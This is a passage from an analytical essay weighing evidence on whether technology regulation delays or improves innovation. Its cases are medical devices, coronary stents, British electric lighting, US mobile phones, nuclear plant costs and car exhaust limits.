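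In a later round of deregulation, in 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Courts had already removed most of the protection from lawsuits that Class II gave manufacturers, so their legal exposure barely changed. Safety also barely changed, and the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. This supports the liability explanation for the earlier improvement and suggests that FDA review had added little to these devices' safety.

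The timing of the earlier moves makes it harder to attribute the difference between devices that left Class II and those that stayed to liability. In slides for an earlier version of the paper, Rogers dates the loss of legal protection for Class II to 1996, so the devices that stayed lost much of their protection at about the same time as those that left.

Even if the explanation is right, it supports replacing approval with liability, not removing approval alone. Liability works as a replacement only if injured people can identify the product that hurt them and the firm can afford to pay.

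### Old products and new ones

Rogers's second explanation is that the devices were mature. When a type of device is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and a trial before sale may reveal some of them. After several decades, engineers know the common failures and have written standards to prevent them, so another review adds less.

To test this, Rogers compared the safety effect of each move with the age of the device type. Moving a type from Class III to Class II tended to raise the share of reported problems that were serious if the type was less than about 30 years old, and to lower it if the type was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the cutoff was about 63 years. More than 80% of today's Class III types are over 30, and a quarter of Class II types are over 63, so the FDA may be able to relax many rules safely. The cutoff ages are rough because Rogers fitted a straight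 line to scattered results. With a different measure of safety, the pattern for moves from Class II to Class I could be due to chance.

The gain in patents from leaving Class III was also largest for the youngest device types, where lighter rules carried the most risk. Rogers says that easing review while people are still discovering how a device fails "can spur innovation but raise risk", and that the estimates cover improvements to established products, not radically new ones. The FDA also reclassified devices that it already considered less dangerous than others in their class, and Fiedler doubts that the results for Class III would apply to the devices that remain there.

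This study is good evidence that governments keep approval rules for too long, but it slightly supports having them when a technology is new. It therefore helps the case against early regulation less than the headline figures suggest.

### How much testing did new stents need?

Coronary stents are mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, and manufacturers constantly bring out new ones. Between 2004 and 2013, Europe required firms to show that their stents were safe, while the US also required them to show that the stents worked, often with a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town (2020) used this difference in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* to estimate how much testing was worthwhile.

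American doctors had an average of 11 stents to choose from, compared with 39 in Europe. Of the European products, 81% never reached the US, but those made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. The rest arrived ten months later than in Europe. In return, doctors knew much more about the American products. Researchers had published a trial for 85% of the stents with FDA approval but only 20% of those sold just in Europe, and the American trials were almost five times as large.

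To check whether doctors valued this information, Grennan and Town looked at European hospitals, which could buy stents while the US trials were still going on. Use of the stents being tested grew and became steadier over time, while use of other stents did neither. Doctors seem to have learned from the trials and preferred stents they could be surer about. They learned almost nothing from everyday use, because nobody systematically recorded which patients did well with which stent.

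The researchers then built a model in which every extra month of trials delays a stent and costs its maker $1.6 million, but leaves doctors less uncertain about it. After T extra months, the remaining uncertainty (measured as a variance) is

1 ÷ (1/q + 1/e + T/m)

where q is how much new stents vary in quality, e is the error in the European tests, and m is the error in a single month of American trials. Because T is in the denominator, the first months of testing help most. In the model's units, the standard deviation of a stent's quality is 0.31 with no testing and 0.19 after European testing. Six more months reduce it to 0.16, but going from 24 extra months to 30 reduces it only from 0.12 to 0.11.

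On these estimates, the best policy was to require 16 or 17 more months of trials than Europe did. The US requirement was close enough to this that the difference could be due to chance. Longer trials in Europe could have raised the total benefit to patients and firms there by 3–6%, or by less than half as much if we account for what Europe was already learning from American trials. If the US had cut its testing to the European level, Europe would have been 6.4% worse off. Comparing the two systems therefore makes Europe's lighter regulation look better than it would be without American testing.

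Testing also made the market bigger. The model predicts that without testing, about half as many patients would receive a stent, because doctors would avoid products they knew little about. This weakens the claim that rules reduce innovation, at least when buyers can't judge quality for themselves.

Grennan and Town note the contrast with Peltzman, but he studied different products and asked whether one law had been worth its cost, while they asked how long trials should be. They also took the stents that firms had invented as given, so their model leaves out devices that nobody developed because the trials looked too expensive. Both systems tested for safety, so the study doesn't show what would happen without safety tests.

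The value of testing before sale depends heavily on how uncertain the products' quality is. If new stents had varied half as much in quality, testing beyond the European level would have been worth almost nothing. If they had varied twice as much, the best trials would have been slightly longer and the benefit to patients about twice as large. This fits Rogers's finding that review matters more for young device types. Proper monitoring after sale is an alternative to long trials. If doctors learned as much from it as they do from trials, at no extra cost, the additional trials would be unnecessary and the total benefit would be up to 18% higher.

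The European Union tightened its device rules in 2017. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation relied mostly on manufacturers' own accounts until this year. The review describes a 2026 economic model of how delays could have this effect. A patent's term starts when the firm files it, so a longer assessment leaves fewer years of protected sales. In the model, giving the riskiest devices three more years of protection would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. If the model is right, a government could keep the tests and compensate firms for some of the lost time.

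### The cost of being first

Some of the delay has little to do with testing. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first device of each new kind to go through FDA approval with the ones that followed. The sample covered 847 approvals of high-risk devices between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than followers, which implies roughly 28 months against 21. Stern estimates the cost of the extra wait at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that going first was an advantage.

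The delay arose because neither the firms nor the FDA knew what evidence the agency would want. Reviewers' need for more time to understand an unfamiliar technology does not seem to explain it, since Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that small, financially constrained firms were 25–52% less common among pioneers than among followers, as we would expect if they could not afford the wait.

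Stern then looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would judge it. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, although the legal standard stayed the same. Some of that drop may reflect experience that reviewers had gained before they wrote the guidance. Stern suggests that the FDA and developers of new devices should start working out evaluation standards well before the first application arrives.

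## Rules that delayed a technology: electric light, mobile phones and nuclear power

A regulator that reviews each product delays it for as long as the review takes. Governments have also delayed technologies by setting terms that put investors off (electric light in Britain), by failing to decide who could enter a market (mobile phones in the US), and by changing the requirements while firms were still building (American nuclear plants). In each case, it is hard to say how much delay the rules caused.

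### Electric light and the 21-year clause

By 1880 electric light was ready to sell on a large scale. Noisy, glaring arc lamps already lit some streets and railway stations, and Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had each demonstrated a gentler bulb for indoor use. On 3 April 1882 the House of Commons ordered the printing of a bill to regulate electricity supply. Gordon, in *The State and Electrical Distribution*, a hostile essay of the period, calls it the first attempt to control the industry by a general Act of Parliament. The bill became law on 18 August, according to *Electric Lighting Act 1882* in Grace's Guide.

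Investors objected most to clause 27, which let a local authority force an electricity company to sell up after 21 years for what the plant was then worth. In an 1886 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading*, a speaker complained that the machinery might by then be worn out or obsolete. The House of Lords had earlier considered a period of only 15 years, with nothing paid for goodwill, the extra a buyer would pay for an established business. Hansard also records the defence of that proposal, which was that a patent gave an inventor a monopoly for only 14 years and that the Tramways Act already contained a similar clause with a period of 21 years.

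A hypothetical example shows why such a clause deters investment. Suppose a company spends £100,000 on a power station in each of two towns, and after 21 years each plant is worth £40,000. In the first town the business has done so well that another company would pay £150,000 for it. In the second it loses money, and nobody would pay more than £20,000. The first town buys the business for £40,000, which is £110,000 less than the shareholders could have got from the other company. The second town declines to buy. The company has to sell the profitable business for less than it is worth and is left with the unprofitable one, so an investor who can't tell in advance which towns will succeed has less reason to invest in either.

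Companies invested little in public supply from 1882 until 1888, when Parliament extended the period to 42 years. Large-scale supply then began. This timing is weaker evidence against the Act than it seems, because a stock market crash hit the industry in the same months as the Act.

In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) report that 39 British electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in London in 1882. Almost half of it went to the Anglo-American Brush company and the firms that had bought rights to its arc lights. Edison, by comparison, raised about £370,000 before 1886. In August 1882 Brush's directors paid out the cash from selling those rights as a special dividend, with a bonus for themselves. In December they told shareholders to put in more money to repay undisclosed bank loans, and the shares collapsed. By the end of 1885 all but one of the firms that had bought the rights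 had closed, and their shareholders got back less than a tenth of their money.

Other electrical companies then struggled to raise money too. One offered £24,300 of shares in 1883 and raised £6,075. Robert Hammond, perhaps the most competent electrical engineer in Britain, closed his company in 1885 because nobody would fund it. Kennedy and Delargy conclude that the Act inhibited investment, with important exceptions, but that Britain fell behind mainly because Brush destroyed itself. Some other historians put more weight on the low price of gas in Britain, which made it hard for electric light to compete.

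Two details support Kennedy and Delargy's view. Investors could read the bill from April, yet shares in Hammond's company peaked in June. This is weak evidence, since people in a boom often ignore bad news. The pattern of investment after the crash is better evidence. Clause 27 applied to companies that supplied electricity, not to those that made generators and lamps, so if it had been the main obstacle, we would expect suppliers to have done worst. But the little investment there was went more heavily, and more successfully, into supply than into equipment. The Act could still have hurt equipment makers indirectly by leaving them with fewer customers.

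So the Act probably delayed public electricity supply, but it doesn't explain the whole lag. A less famous part of the Act may have done more lasting damage. It put local authorities in charge of regulation just before larger power stations serving wider areas became the cheapest way to make electricity. This arrangement was hard to undo, and according to Kennedy and Delargy it remained an impediment for decades.

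The Locomotive Act of 1865, which people often mention alongside the Electric Lighting Act, covered any vehicle on public roads that moved by steam or other non-animal power. In practice this meant heavy steam engines, as there were no petrol cars in 1865, though the Act is often described as a law about cars. Each engine needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, though somebody still had to walk ahead, and exempted light vehicles in 1896, about ten years after the first petrol cars. The Act was a plausible response to steam engines that frightened horses, and its main fault was that it stayed in force after the technology had changed. It is hard to tell how much it delayed British motoring, because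 petrol cars were rare and unreliable everywhere before the mid-1890s.

### Mobile phones that waited for a decision

The US phone company AT&T invented the cellular phone network, and the technology was ready for use by the early 1970s. A network needs radio frequencies, and in the US only the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could assign them. AT&T argued that each city should have one operator, because one large network would use the frequencies most efficiently. Potential rivals wanted the FCC to keep AT&T out because the company already had a monopoly on ordinary phone service. The FCC changed its decision before settling on two operators per city in the early 1980s. The first US service opened in Chicago in late 1983, after cellular networks had already opened in Japan and Scandinavia.

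Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, tried to estimate what the delay had cost. Economists usually value a product by its consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. For a product that isn't on sale yet, Hausman used the economist John Hicks's idea of treating it as if it were on sale at a price so high that nobody buys it, called its virtual price. Launching the product then has the same effect as cutting its price from that level to the real one.

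The sum is easy if demand follows a straight line. Let p be the price, q the number of buyers and e the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Sales reach zero at a price of p(1 + 1/e), so the surplus is a triangle with area

½ × q × (p/e) = pq ÷ 2e

Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on mobile service, and Hausman used prices in the 30 largest cities to estimate the price elasticity of demand, e, at 0.51. The formula then gives a surplus of about $24 billion a year. Hausman treated this as a lower limit because a few people might be willing to pay far more than the rest, which would make the demand curve bend upwards at high prices. Using a curved demand line, he estimated the surplus at about $50 billion, with a standard error of $23 billion.

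The same triangle explains why keeping a product off the market usually costs far more than distorting its price. For example, a service might cost $40 a month to provide. Nobody would pay $100 for it, but each $1 reduction from that price would bring in another million buyers.

| Situation | Buyers | Consumer surplus per month | Extra profit for sellers | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equals cost ($40) | 60 million | $1,800m | none | none |
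| A rule raises the price to $44 | 56 million | $1,568m | $224m | $8m |
| A rule keeps the service off the market | none | none | none | $1,800m |

When the price rises by 10%, most of what buyers lose goes to the sellers. Society loses only what the four million people who give up the service would have gained from it, which is little because they didn't value it much above its cost. When the service is missing, everyone loses the whole benefit of it, including the people who would have paid $99. Hausman and Sidak (2014), in *Telecommunications Regulation*, therefore call distorted prices a second-order loss and delayed services a first-order one. They argue that regulators spent decades on distorted prices and gave too little attention to delays.

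### Did the delay really cost $100 billion?

Hausman estimated the loss from the mobile phone delay by calculating what the service would have been worth in 1983 if it had already existed for ten years. With the prices and demand of 1994, it would have been worth $49.8 billion that year. If the price had been 50% higher, the figure would have been $33.5 billion, and if demand had also been half as strong, $16.7 billion. Hausman put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion. An earlier study by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley estimated it at about $85 billion.

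Hausman made a similar estimate for voice mail. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer it through its own exchanges. The FCC refused, and a court order breaking up the company then prohibited the local phone companies from offering it. They began offering it in 1990, and by 1994 it was worth $1.27 billion a year to customers. The FCC had feared that AT&T would make its captive phone customers pay for voice mail. Hausman calculated that the economic waste from such a cross-subsidy would have been less than $100,000.

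Two economists commented on the paper when it came out. Ariel Pakes thought the lower estimates were about right and gave reason to examine the FCC closely, but he trusted Hausman's rough calculations more than his statistics. The data covered only the prices companies had charged, so the estimated value of the service to its keenest users depended on the assumed shape of the demand curve. The model also left out close substitutes such as car phones, and Hausman had not asked whether the delay brought any benefits.

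Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, named some possible benefits of the delays. In 1974 and 1975 the FCC had planned to give all the frequencies to a single operator, so an earlier start might have meant a monopoly. The FCC might also have been withholding permission for voice mail to make AT&T open its network to competitors. Hausman replied that this made consumers the pawns. Rosston was defending his employer, but Hausman had an interest too, because he had testified for local phone companies in a dispute over FCC rules that he attacks in the same paper.

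Rosston's most damaging objection was about the price of handsets, which fell from $2,600 in 1983 to $250 in 1991. In the 1970s the price would have been higher by much more than 50%. The straight-line formula gives a rough idea of the effect. The average bill was $49 a month, so with an elasticity of 0.51 sales would reach zero at about $145. (Hausman gives $97, but that appears to be the bill plus the average surplus, and his $24 billion total is consistent with $145.) Spreading the price of the 1983 handset over three years, as Hausman did, adds $72 a month and brings the total to $121. At that price there would be a quarter as many subscribers and a sixteenth of the surplus, or about $1.5 billion a year instead of $24 billion.

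This figure is probably too low, because some early customers would have paid far more than $145 and an earlier start might have made phones cheaper sooner. But it suggests that $100 billion is too high. Hausman's estimate is much more reliable for the mobile phones of the 1990s than for the bulky, expensive phones that people could have bought in the 1970s. Still, even $15 billion over ten years would be a very large cost of indecision, and the FCC's reasons for the delay don't come close to justifying it.

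AT&T, like the FCC, failed to see what mobile phones would be worth. It once forecast about one million American subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996.

Hausman's two cases were also successes, and many new services fail. Prieger's study of the same commission includes ordinary services too, though it counts the missing services instead of estimating their value. Together, the two studies make a strong case that the FCC's control of entry held back new phone services. In both of Hausman's examples, the regulator was trying to manage competition rather than protect the public from danger.

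### Nuclear plants and rules that changed during construction

Nuclear power is a better test of safety regulation. Construction costs rose very quickly in the US. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1980s study by the US Energy Information Administration, covers plants begun between 1966 and 1977. Those begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in 1974–75 cost about $3,100, both in 1982 dollars and including interest. Three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land. Average construction time rose from 91 months to 132.

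Safety requirements multiplied over the same period. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count by the analyst Charles Komanoff, who found that federal guides on acceptable design and construction went from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, and workers sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it.

Changes during construction are expensive partly because they feed on themselves. A longer project is exposed to more rule changes, each change makes the project longer, and so on. Let B be the number of years a plant would take under fixed rules, n the number of major changes each year, and w the years of rework that each one adds. The total time T is then

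T = B + nwT, which gives T = B ÷ (1 − nw)

Suppose a plant would take six years to build under fixed rules, and each rule change adds a month. Construction would take nine years with four changes a year and 12 years with six. A 50% increase in the rate of changes doubles the delay, from three years to six, because more changes arrive during the extra construction time. Real projects are more complicated, but the Energy Information Administration describes the same interaction and found that a 1% longer construction period was associated with a 1.2% higher cost, even before interest.

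Those who blame regulation most strongly point to two sudden jumps in reactor costs and construction times. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, dates the first to 1971. A federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that nuclear licensing had to follow a new environmental law, and licensing stopped for two years while officials rewrote their standards. Reactors finished under the new standards took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. The second jump followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, after which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed hundreds of new requirements. Reactors under construction at the time that were later finished had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. These figures exclude interest, so the extra cost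 can't simply be due to longer borrowing.

The timing is persuasive, but the second comparison makes the accident's effect look larger than it was. Projects already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in 1979, so badly run plants are overrepresented in the later group.

### How much of the increase did regulation cause?

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of one standard type of plant, a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in cost came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervisors' pay and temporary buildings on the site. The rest came from the pumps, pipes and concrete, and the labour to install them.

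Regulation could still have caused some of that 72% of the increase, because a cost breakdown of this kind shows what companies bought but not why they had to buy it. Indirect costs include paying supervisors to fill in inspection forms and engineers to redraw plans after a rule changes. The government database behind the figures lists new safety rules, companies' reactions to them, rework, inflexible quality checks and low morale as causes, without separating their effects.

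Workers also became much less productive. In American construction generally, the amount of material installed per hour of work fell by about 14% over the period that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied. At nuclear plants it fell five to six times as fast, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980 that again suggests Three Mile Island was a cause. But in a survey at six plants, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which is mostly a failure of management.

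To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the thick steel and concrete shell around a reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on the site, about 30% to research and design changes, and most of the remainder to a general decline in performance. The safety figure covers only one building, whose direct costs were 3–4% of the plant's total, though people sometimes quote it as regulation's share of nuclear cost growth. Even for that building, it is closer to a minimum than a best estimate of regulation's share, because some of the design changes were meant to make the reactor safer and the researchers counted part of the work of meeting stricter quality standards as research. They assigned the shares using engineering judgment and published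 documents, so another team could reasonably arrive at different ones.

The most recent estimate is from Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*. They compared a well-run American plant from 1987, which cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months to build, with a typical one, which cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. They then modelled who had caused the difference.

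| Who caused it | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management teams | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| The regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator's share rests partly on an assumption, since Forsyth and colleagues blamed the regulator for all the rework that came from starting with an unfinished design. They describe the exercise as stylised. Both plants were also built under the NRC, so any cost that its rules added to every plant is in both figures and cancels out. The 22% is therefore an estimate of why some plants did worse than others under broadly the same regulator, not of how much cheaper nuclear power would have been with lighter rules.

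Management clearly affected the cost of nuclear plants. The Energy Information Administration found that they cost about 35% less when the electricity company ran the construction itself instead of hiring a manager. Its researchers wanted to separate the effects of regulation from those of management, but couldn't with the data they had.

Other countries also regulated reactor safety, without the same results. France built each reactor in its first large series in 65 to 90 months, and costs rose only modestly within the series. According to Pielke, South Korea's latest reactors cost about 40% less than its first. Each country built the same design many times under one state-owned company, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four competing suppliers. The Breakthrough Institute replies that French costs also rose with each new series, and that the latest French design has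 two containment shells and four independent backup cooling systems. On this view, regulation raises costs mainly by requiring more steel and concrete, which a comparison of construction times doesn't measure.

A nuclear plant can be expensive even when the rules stay steady. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. Pielke reports that the US Department of Energy traced the overruns to faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and inexperienced workers. None of these was a new rule imposed during construction. But earlier regulation contributed to the workers' inexperience, because it was one reason the US had hardly built a reactor in 30 years.

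Regulation was therefore a major cause of the increase, and changing the rules during construction was probably the most wasteful part of it. Nobody has a reliable figure for regulation's share of the increase, because the 22% and 30% estimates leave out important costs of regulation and the 2.8-fold jump after Three Mile Island includes a lot that regulation didn't cause.

### The coal that power stations burned instead

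Nuclear cost overruns harm the wider public as well as electricity companies and their customers. When a nuclear plant opens late or never opens, other power stations make the electricity, and in the US many of them burned coal. In a 2007 paper in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power, including accidents.

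A large reactor produces about seven terawatt-hours a year. If coal plants supply that electricity instead, around 170 people die early for each year the reactor is delayed. If a set of safety rules delays 50 such reactors by a year each, about 8,500 people die early, so the rules would have to prevent at least that many expected deaths from accidents to be justified on health grounds alone.

The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation. The Breakthrough Institute reports that the roughly two million people living within 50 miles received an average dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and that long-term studies found no detectable effect on health. But safety rules are meant to prevent accidents, including much worse ones, and nobody knows how many they prevented. The estimate of 170 deaths is also uncertain, because American coal plants differ from European ones, gas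 or other sources would have filled some of the gap, and some cancelled reactors would have had few customers, since demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

Even if the true number is a third as large, it belongs in the calculation. Regulators who looked only at radiation left out a larger and more certain danger, much as a drug regulator can overlook patients who die waiting for a treatment. In the inequality at the start, L has to include the harm that the delayed technology would have prevented.

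### Which of these were early safety rules?

Few of these cases are the kind that opponents of early regulation need, in which a government tried to prevent harm from a new technology before understanding it and did more damage than good.

| Rule | Main purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Electric Lighting Act, clause 27 | Let towns take over local electricity companies | About two years after large-scale sales began |
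| Locomotive Act | Keep road users safe from steam engines | After steam engines were on the roads, but 20 years before petrol cars |
| FCC decisions on mobile phones | Share out radio frequencies and limit AT&T's power | Before anyone could buy the service |
| FCC decisions on voice mail | Stop AT&T charging phone customers for a new service | Before the phone companies could sell it |
| Nuclear requirements of the 1970s | Protect the public and the environment | After work had begun on dozens of plants |

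The early electricity and telephone rules are good evidence that governments can do great damage when they decide who may enter a new market and on what terms. The government did have to make some decision about radio frequencies, because two networks on the same frequency would interfere with each other. But it could have decided quickly and corrected the decision later. Instead, the FCC held long hearings, which gave every company with something to lose a chance to delay its competitors. A safety regulator could cause similar delays if it let established firms contest a newcomer's licence application.

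The most expensive nuclear safety rules came late. If regulators destroyed nuclear power, as Cochrane says, they did it largely by adding requirements after companies had chosen their designs and poured the concrete. That is an argument for acting earlier, so that the main requirements are settled before construction starts. But nobody knew in 1970 what Three Mile Island would reveal in 1979, and a government that had refused to change its rules could not have corrected the mistakes in them.

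Pielke suggests handling this by requiring regulators to show a substantial hazard before they change the design of a plant under construction. Less urgent improvements could then wait for the next plant, when they would cost much less to include.

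## Rules that produced better technology: car exhausts and air safety

Rules about approval and market entry usually delay a technology, even when they bring other benefits. In the 1990s, the business economist Michael Porter proposed that environmental rules can also improve technology, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. A firm that has to pollute less may redesign its production and find savings its managers had overlooked.

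The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* describes the two main forms of the hypothesis that economists test. The weak form holds that environmental rules prompt some innovation. The strong form holds that this innovation more than repays the cost of the rule, so firms end up more productive. The usual objection is that a firm that could make money by redesigning its factory would do so without a government order.

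The weak form has good support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which pooled 58 papers from around the world, found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. Some of the additional green innovation may have displaced other research, as Kneller and Manderson found in Britain.

The evidence for the strong form is mixed. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications, and the most common result was no statistically significant effect. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation* describes work by Lanoie and colleagues, who found that regulation raised research spending but left businesses worse off overall.

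The effects also varied widely between firms. When governments in 11 countries tightened their environmental policies, the most productive fifth of manufacturers gained and the least productive half lost, according to the OECD. Whole industries did better than these firm-level results suggest, partly because the weakest firms closed. Lu and Pless (2025), in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, found a similar pattern in China, where a rule from the late 1990s raised productivity by 5% at regulated firms in cleaner industries and left it unchanged in dirtier ones. Firm closures explain some of the gain.

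A rule can fail the strong test and still be worth having, because c and g don't include the benefit to people who breathe the air. If cleaner air is worth B to them, the rule is worthwhile when B + g is greater than c. Rules on car exhausts are the best-known example.

### The limits that carmakers called impossible

In 1951 the chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit showed that car exhaust was a major cause of smog in southern California. Within a few years Eugene Houdry built a partial remedy, the catalytic converter. This is a metal case in the exhaust pipe with a coating, usually platinum, that helps turn pollutants into harmless gases. But the lead in petrol coated the platinum and stopped it working, so Houdry turned to forklifts and factory chimneys instead, according to Distillations' *Clean Machine* (2015).

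California then found a way to learn what was feasible. A 1963 law allowed the state to require exhaust controls one year after it certified that practical, affordable devices existed. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, describes what followed. In March 1964 the car companies said they could not fit such devices before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the car companies announced that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.

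Congress went much further in the Clean Air Act of 1970. New cars had to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by 1975 than the limits then allowed, and nitrogen oxides had to fall by nearly as much by 1976. According to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a study for California's air regulator, Congress based these limits on health and deliberately went beyond what existing technology could do. That made them technology-forcing standards. The Act limited emissions and let the companies choose how to comply, so it did not require catalytic converters, though people often say it did.

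The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant one extra year to companies that had made a real effort and still could not comply. Five manufacturers applied in 1972, saying the technology was not ready for mass production. Lee Iacocca of Ford claimed the limits could stop American car production. Chrysler warned in a full-page newspaper advertisement that the limits could add $1,300 to the cost of buying a car and driving it for five years. The oil company Mobil ran an advertisement headed "The $66 billion mistake".

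Engelhard, a catalyst maker developing a converter with Ford, publicly contradicted its customer. It had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the 1975 emissions limits, and later that year the company reached the full 50,000 miles the law required. Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers could not yet buy, and had not followed the official driving test. Chrysler moved its business to another supplier. Engelhard's officials called this a punishment, which Chrysler denied.

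The EPA refused the extra year, the manufacturers sued, and a court told the agency to hold new hearings. In 1973 the EPA gave them the year, but it set interim limits for 1975 that were about half those for 1974, strict enough to push most companies towards catalytic converters.

Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits, but their competitors undermined their case. Honda had already built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. General Motors testified that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price, though it had spent perhaps $215 million developing them and so had a reason to favour rules that called for them. Congress kept the interim limits, and about 85% of 1975 cars had converters.

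### The three-way converter

The first converters did not remove nitrogen oxides. To reduce them, engineers fed some exhaust back into the engine and delayed the spark, which wasted fuel and made cars worse to drive. A three-way converter can remove all three pollutants, but only if the engine runs on about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air it removes much less nitrogen oxide, and with more fuel it removes much less of the other two. Engineers solved this by putting an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and used a small computer to keep adjusting the mixture.

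In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called this system "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California announced that a Volvo with a three-way converter had met every limit in the 1970 Act with room to spare and used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos on sale in other states. Critics pointed out that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles and that the system had been shown to work only on a four-cylinder engine. Within two years General Motors was planning to put three-way converters in all its 1981 cars.

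Suppliers developed most of the core technology. Engelhard made the Volvo's catalyst, and the German company Bosch made its sensor, electronic controls and fuel injection. Dexter points out that the catalyst makers had a huge market to win and no other car products to put at risk. Volvo and Saab, whose costs were rising, used the new system to defend their American sales. Without such competitors, the EPA and Congress would have relied mostly on the big manufacturers' claims about what was possible, and Dexter thinks the limits might well have been much weaker.

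The manufacturers were right that they would not meet the original dates:

| Pollutant | Limit in 1970 (grams per mile) | Limit under the 1970 Act | Original date | Date it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | None | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Even in 1981 and 1982, the EPA let about a third of petrol cars exceed the carbon monoxide limit. The companies lobbied hard for these delays, so the delays don't prove that the dates were impossible. But if the government had held every company to the 1975 deadline, it might have had to ban most new cars or back down completely.

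### What the exhaust limits cost

Emission limits hurt fuel economy and performance most just before catalytic converters arrived, when manufacturers met the limits by adjusting the engine. Horsepower fell in the larger cars of the early 1970s but stayed fairly stable in small ones. Converters let engineers tune engines for efficiency again, and Chen and colleagues cite estimates that the 1975 converter saved its owner $65 to $310 overall.

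By 1981 the equipment cost roughly $875–1,350 per car in 2002 dollars. Chrysler had warned of a $1,300 cost, or about $5,300 in 2002 dollars, though that figure included fuel and repairs. The EPA later compared forecasts with actual costs and found that its own had been within 20%, while the manufacturers' ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. The agency was judging its own work, but industry forecasts made during a fight over a rule deserve some scepticism.

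Lost innovation is harder to measure. Manufacturers complained that they had to keep moving engineers from other projects to emissions work. Chrysler and Honda had developed engines that burned fuel efficiently without a converter, but these had difficulty meeting the strictest nitrogen oxide limits. The limits therefore favoured converters, even though the law did not name them. Dexter did not determine whether they had kept a better alternative off the market.

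The rules also had a benefit that nobody in the 1970s had foreseen. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, traces how the effort to control combustion helped fill cars with sensors and computers. Carmakers would surely have adopted electronics eventually, so the rules account for some of the speed of the change, but not for the whole change.

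### How much cleaner the rules made cars

New American cars now emit over 99% less of each of the three pollutants per mile than cars did before regulation. To find out how much of this decline the rules caused, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues compared vehicles facing different limits, such as cars with light trucks and Californian models with those sold elsewhere, and checked whether emissions fell when the limits did. Their paper, *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, estimates that the rules caused 50–100% of the decline and finds no effect on horsepower or fuel economy.

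It is hard to see what else would have caused such a large fall. A driver who buys a cleaner car pays the whole extra cost but gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* reports that in 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market.

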